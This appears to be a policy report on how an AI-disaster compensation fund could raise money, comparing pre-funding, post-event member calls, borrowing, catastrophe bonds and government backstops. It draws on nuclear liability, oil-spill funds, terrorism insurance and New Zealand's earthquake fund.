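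A private fund that holds Treasury bonds can sell them to other investors when it needs cash. The Nuclear Waste Fund is a government account, so its bonds are a debt that one part of the government owes another. The Treasury has already spent the companies' payments on other things. To pay for a repository, the government would have to raise taxes, borrow from the public or cut other spending, as it would if the fund did not exist.

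The balance records a promise, but the Department of Energy can spend from the fund only what Congress appropriates each year, and it needs approval in advance to borrow, as Cawley (2009) explained for the Congressional Budget Office. The department's *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $12.04 million, the same as Congress provided in each of the previous two years. At that rate, the present balance would last more than 4,000 years.

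The government never collected the companies' nuclear waste, so they store it at their reactors and sue for the cost, which taxpayers pay. Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*, cite an official 2024 estimate of $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion in future damages. According to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion*, the payments come from a separate Treasury account for legal judgments, not from the Department of Energy.

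A government-run AI fund under the same rules could hold $20 billion and be unable to pay a hospital bill without a vote in Congress. A private mutual with the same bonds could sell them on the day of the disaster. If a government holds the money, the law would have to let the fund pay claims automatically, up to its balance, as soon as an event qualifies.

The 2013 ruling also matters for how such a law sets the levy. An AI fund's estimates would be at least as uncertain as those for the cost of a repository, and a member could ask a court to stop a levy that officials could not show to be right. A legislature could prevent this by fixing an opening levy, indexing it every year, and keeping it in force until the fund's managers have evidence for a different figure. The nuclear waste law also had a default fee, but it required a yearly finding on whether that fee was adequate, and the court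 stopped the fee because the Secretary would not make that finding.

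## Should the money be collected before a disaster or after it?

A fund that saves in advance has to look after its members' money for decades, and customers paid into the Nuclear Waste Fund for a repository that the government never built. AI developers could instead pay only after a disaster. Nobody would then have to guess how often disasters will happen in order to set a levy, but the industry would have to pay just after suffering the disaster.

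A fund can raise the money by saving levies in advance, calling on its members afterwards, borrowing against future levies, selling catastrophe bonds or relying on a government backstop. The table compares these options for the running example, a $20 billion event once in 25 years on average. The bond price assumes that investors charge five to seven times the expected loss, as Reti and Weil estimate for AI.

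| Method | Who bears the risk | Cost in quiet years | How fast it pays | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving in advance | Members, and victims until the fund is full | $0.8 billion a year at the fair levy | At once, up to the balance | The disaster comes before the fund has saved enough |
| Calls on members | The members still solvent | Almost nothing | Over several years | Members cannot pay |
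| Borrowing | Later members | A fee for the credit line | Within days, if the fund arranged the loan beforehand | Lenders withdraw, or later levies fall short |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | $4 billion to $5.6 billion a year | From weeks to years, depending on the trigger | The trigger does not match the harm |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers | Nothing, or a fee | Quickly, if the law already provides the money | The legislature refuses or lets the promise lapse |

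### The American nuclear system

American nuclear operators rely mainly on money collected after an accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit operators' liability and guarantee some compensation to the public. Operators must buy as much liability insurance as is available on the market for each plant site, currently $500 million. The average premium for a site was about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

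If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, whoever caused it. Each owes up to $158.0 million per reactor, so the second layer can raise $15.0 billion. The maximum rises with consumer prices. A 5% surcharge can bring the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Trout and colleagues put the industry's share at $13 billion, which is close to what the lower maximum in force before 2023 would have raised.

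Reactor owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident happens, and then at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor. The industry could therefore raise no more than $2.3 billion a year and would need more than six years to pay in full. This protects owners from a sudden bill, but victims may have to wait. Once payments pass 15% of the money available, a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first.

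The act does not commit any money to the third layer, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as covering losses above the industry's share. Congress promises only to "thoroughly review" the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*. The act does not specify where the money would come from.

No accident has ever reached the second layer. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when the first layer was $140 million. Insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Adjusters quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families later returned what they had not spent. Insurers also repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. This is good evidence that private insurance can pay promptly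 for a modest accident, but nobody has tested whether the owners of 95 reactors would pay $15 billion.

Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The industry's liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion, leaving taxpayers or the victims to bear the remaining $42 billion or more.

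The value of the subsidy depends on how often such an accident happens, which nobody knows. If it happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, the uncovered $42 billion would amount to $4.2 million per reactor each year, well above the average site's insurance premium. At one in 100,000, it would be $420,000. Supporters reply that victims might get less money, and get it later, by suing one operator in the ordinary courts. That is a fair point, since an operator with few assets could not pay $90 billion with or without a limit. The government has earned a modest income from the scheme, but that doesn't show how large the subsidy is, because no accident has yet reached the limit.

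### Oil importers

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which have 123 member countries, bill oil importers after tanker spills. The shipowner's insurer usually pays first. Up to $1 billion is available for an incident, and the funds have dealt with more than 150 incidents in over 45 years, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year must contribute to the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds. A small general fund pays roughly the first £4 million per incident. For larger spills, the organisation sets up a separate fund and bills importers according to how much oil they received in the year before the spill, so an importer cannot reduce its share by buying less oil afterwards. An AI fund could copy this rule, so that a developer could not avoid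 paying by closing a product or leaving the fund after a disaster.

After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002, importers received bills totalling £119 million, due between March 2004 and March 2014 (IOPC Funds, 2025). The first and largest bill was 5.5 pence a tonne, or about £55,000 for a company that had received a million tonnes of oil. Claims exceeded the maximum available, and a Spanish court did not order the organisation to pay up to its limit until March 2019, according to an IOPC Funds meeting paper (2025).

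Collecting the money after a disaster still requires estimating the costs. For the 1999 *Erika* oil spill, importers paid £118 million by 2003 and got back £51.2 million in 2012 and 2014. The refunds included interest, but the companies had gone without the money for about a decade.

Oil importers are a good group to bill after a spill because there are many of them and people keep buying oil. But an AI disaster might drive customers away from every developer at once.

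### Insurance customers

The US terrorism insurance programme is the closest existing scheme to borrowing against later levies. The government pays part of the insurers' losses, then recovers the money through a surcharge on commercial policies.

Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in premiums from the relevant kinds of policy last year, and a terrorist attack costs it $700 million. The insurer pays the first $200 million, which is 20% of its premiums, and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the other $400 million. If the whole industry's payments stay below $58.7 billion, the threshold for 2026, the government must collect 140% of what it spent, here $560 million, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). It does so through a surcharge on every policy of the relevant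 kinds, even if the customer never bought terrorism cover. Insurers collected $327 billion in premiums on those policies in 2025, so $560 million would add less than 0.2% to a year's premiums.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) recommends the same method for a federal cyber reinsurance programme, at least in its first years, because a government cannot set prepaid premiums accurately without data on losses. The argument applies equally to AI. But the terrorism programme has never paid a claim, so nobody knows whether the government could keep a surcharge in place if customers who had nothing to do with an attack complained.

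The promise can also lapse, because the programme expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. The House of Representatives voted in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, according to the Office of Congressman Mike Flood's *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026).

In an AI version, the government might pay victims $20 billion and then collect $28 billion from developers. If the developers earned $100 billion a year, as the five imaginary companies in the levy example did, a 5% surcharge would raise the $28 billion in 5.6 years. If the disaster halved their revenue, the surcharge would take more than 11 years.

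A private loan would depend on the same revenue. Repaying $20 billion over ten years at 6% interest would cost members $2.7 billion a year, or $27 billion in all, and there is a 33% chance of another disaster before they finished. Lenders would know about that risk. The US Treasury can lend to a damaged industry because it can tax almost everyone if the industry never recovers.

### New Zealand's homeowners

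New Zealand collects money before disasters through a levy that homeowners pay with their insurance premiums. The levy goes into a public fund for earthquakes and other natural hazards, which held NZ$5.9 billion when earthquakes struck Canterbury in 2010 and 2011. According to the NZ Herald, the fund had to pay the first NZ$1.5 billion of claims from each earthquake, reinsurers had to pay the next NZ$2.5 billion, and the fund was responsible for anything above that. The government guaranteed any claims the fund could not pay.

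The Earthquake Commission (EQC), which ran the fund, then reported a loss of NZ$7.1 billion. That wiped out the fund on paper and left the government to cover a NZ$1.2 billion shortfall, according to Insurance Day's *NZ government left to fund NZ$1.2bn quake fund shortfall*. Claims took years to settle, so the cash lasted longer than the accounts implied. EQC says reinsurers paid more than $5 billion towards the Canterbury claims, while it had paid just over $3 billion in premiums since 1988. EQC also paid the government $10 million a year for its guarantee, a fee that would take 120 years to repay a NZ$1.2 billion shortfall.

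Saving in advance worked for people whose homes were damaged. The fund's savings and its reinsurance met most of the bill, and the government paid a small part. But the country has struggled to rebuild the fund. Officials warned that refilling it to NZ$1.75 billion, the level at which reinsurance then began, might take about 30 years, according to Asia Insurance Review's *New Zealand* (2018).

By June 2026 New Zealand's natural hazard fund held only about NZ$800 million, while its reinsurance began at NZ$2.2 billion. The government would therefore have to find up to NZ$1.4 billion after a large disaster, according to Insurance Business' *NHC secures record reinsurance cover but taxpayer gap remains*. The country started with large savings, but it now relies on taxpayers to cover the gap between the fund and the reinsurance, as well as any losses above the reinsurance.

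### Could AI companies pay afterwards?

The nuclear industry can divide a bill among 95 reactors, so if the owner of one could not pay, the second layer would lose about 1% of its money. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. If five members promise to split the cost of a $20 billion disaster equally after it happens, each owes $4 billion. If the company that caused it goes bankrupt, the other four owe $5 billion each. If another fails, the remaining three owe about $6.7 billion each.

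A cap on each member's bill would protect the surviving companies from having to cover a failed member's share, but it would not protect victims from the shortfall. If five companies can each owe no more than $4 billion and one fails, the fund collects $16 billion instead of $20 billion.

The members would also differ in size. In the levy example, the five companies have annual revenues of $45 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion. A call of $4 billion on each would equal half of the agent company's annual revenue and twice the open-weight developer's. If neither could pay, the other three would each owe $6.7 billion, which is 44% of the cloud company's revenue. Sharing the bill in proportion to revenue would reduce the burden on the small companies. If the agent company caused the disaster and failed, the others would each owe about 22% of a year's revenue.

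The disaster might shrink that revenue just as payment came due. Governments could suspend models like the one that failed, and customers might cancel contracts with every developer. Companies that rely on selling shares or borrowing would have trouble replacing the lost income. Trout and colleagues compare the likely effect to that of Three Mile Island, with damage to the whole industry's reputation.

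Suppose that each of the four surviving companies has a 10% chance of being unable to pay. If these failures are independent, there is a 66% chance that all four pay and almost no chance that none does. If a shared cause would make all four fail together, there is a 10% chance that the fund collects nothing. The fund collects 90% of the money on average in both cases, so the average doesn't show this difference in risk.

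Longer payment periods would help. If each of five members paid its $4 billion over five years, it would owe $800 million a year. But someone would have to advance the money to victims, and there would be an 18% chance of a second disaster before members had finished paying for the first. The fund could also ask members to back their promises with bank guarantees or deposits. These would cost something even in years without a disaster, but a guarantee from a bank with little exposure to AI would still hold if the developer could not pay.

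### Shared residual liability

Friedman's plan is a form of call in which the other frontier developers pay whatever the company at fault cannot. If that company could pay $8 billion of a $20 billion disaster, the other four would owe $12 billion between them. Friedman suggests a formula that estimates each company's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI, so that safer companies would owe less. The FDIC similarly combines several measures to set a bank's levy.

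He expects this threat to change behaviour before anything goes wrong. Companies might agree to outside audits or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models. They might also insure each other through a mutual that offers more cover to members that take more precautions. He proposes an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on safety without fear of prosecution.

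Moral hazard is the obvious worry, but Friedman points out that the present system already has this problem, because the public bears whatever a company cannot pay and has little power over the company. Under his plan, the cost would fall on competitors, who understand the technology and have a reason to object. That is a good argument for making companies watch each other, but it is less convincing as a way to guarantee payment, because a company can monitor its rivals carefully and still be unable to pay what one of them owes.

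The plan could also bankrupt developers that had been careful if the disaster were large enough. Friedman uses Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, as an example of a loss beyond one company's means. If an AI disaster cost that much and the company at fault paid $5 billion, the other four would owe $30 billion each. A limit on each company's share could prevent those bankruptcies, but victims would again need a backstop.

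The plan also depends on ordinary liability law, since the other companies owe nothing unless a court finds one developer liable. It is not yet clear how often courts will do so, and a legal dispute could delay the first payment by years. Friedman's plan works better as a layer above insurance and a cash reserve, which he allows for, than as the only source of money.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond removes the risk that no one can pay after a disaster, because investors hand over the money at the start, but it is expensive. In the running example, investors in a $20 billion bond would expect to lose 4% of their money, or $800 million, a year. If they charged five to seven times that loss, members would pay $4 billion to $5.6 billion a year.

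For $4 billion a year, members could save the whole $20 billion in five years and keep it if no disaster came. Bonds are therefore poor value as a permanent replacement for savings. They are more useful in the first few years, when a new fund has no savings and a disaster would do it the most harm.

Investors would probably ask for a high return even if they trusted the estimate. Unlike most hurricanes, an AI disaster would lower the price of technology shares, so investors would lose money on the bond and their other holdings at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They also propose an independent index of each developer's safety, with riskier companies paying more.

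The trigger is the harder problem, because court rulings are slow and measurable events are an imprecise guide to harm. For example, a trigger based on the resources an AI system seizes could miss a blackout caused by a person using a model, and it might be set off by agents that broke into a company's servers but did little damage. Reti and Weil also consider a threshold for total AI losses across the industry. This would avoid arguments over which company was responsible, but it would weaken each developer's reason to be careful, since a rival's losses could release the money.

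Under one proposal, a measurable event would move the bond's money into escrow, and a court ruling would release it to victims. This would stop investors from taking the money back during litigation, but victims would still have to wait for the ruling. A fund with some cash of its own could pay them in the meantime and claim the money back from the bond.

Trout and colleagues expect bonds to play a small part. They estimate that bonds provide about 0.5% of cover even in the cyber market, where losses are better understood. Reti and Weil argue that the price of AI bonds would show how dangerous investors think AI is, and that a failure to sell them would also be informative. Trout and colleagues doubt that the price would reveal much, because investors know far less than developers do and somebody would still have to assess the risk before issuing a bond.

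### A tower of layers

A fund can combine these methods so that each covers the losses it suits best. The tower below would pay for a $20 billion disaster caused by one of five developers. The sums are illustrative.

| Band of loss | Who pays | Money in place beforehand | Cost in quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | The company at fault, from insurance and its own money | Whatever insurance it can buy | Its own premium |
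| $1 billion to $5 billion | The pooled reserve | $4 billion in cash | $160 million a year at the fair levy |
| $5 billion to $8 billion | Investors in catastrophe bonds | $3 billion, held separately | $600 million to $840 million a year |
| $8 billion to $20 billion | The other four developers, $3 billion each on average | None | Nothing, or the cost of guarantees |
| Above $20 billion | The government | None | Nothing, unless it charges a fee |

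The fund now has to hold $4 billion in cash instead of $20 billion. If members keep paying $0.8 billion a year, they fill it in five years instead of 25, and the chance that a disaster comes first falls from 63% to 18%. As with any payout cap, that gain disappears if they cut the levy to the fair $160 million.

The bond layer covers 15% of the loss but costs about as much a year as the fair levy for the whole disaster. Members could drop it after saving another $3 billion, which would take less than four years at $0.8 billion a year.

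Only the four companies not at fault share the call, so their bills do not rise if the company that caused the disaster goes bankrupt. If that company had neither insurance nor money, there would still be a gap of up to $1 billion at the bottom. In the levy example, with the agent company at fault, a call of $12 billion would be about 13% of the others' yearly revenue, or a little over 4% a year if they paid over three years.

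The fund would first use its $4 billion in cash, which could pay for victims' hospital bills and emergency repairs while the bond's trustees checked the trigger and the other developers raised their shares. If it paid out faster than money from the calls came in, it could borrow against them, ideally through a credit line that the government had agreed to beforehand.

The tower also reduces the cash needed to cover a longer period, though not the losses. In the earlier calculation, a fund needed $60 billion, enough for three disasters, to have a 99.5% chance of lasting ten years. With this tower, it would need $12 billion in cash. But three disasters would also require $36 billion in calls within a decade, and investors might refuse to buy new bonds after losing the first $3 billion.

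Much of the risk moves to the government. If two of the four surviving companies could not pay the $3 billion they each owed, the fund would be $6 billion short. A government that wanted to guarantee payment could lend the missing money and recover it through a surcharge, as the terrorism programme is meant to do.

Very large disasters would cost the government more. In the heavy-tailed version of the example, where events still cost $20 billion on average, losses from about 19% of events would exceed the top of the tower. The losses above that point would make up 38% of the total expected cost, or about $300 million a year. If the government promised to cover them for free, developers would receive a subsidy of that size every year, including years without a disaster.
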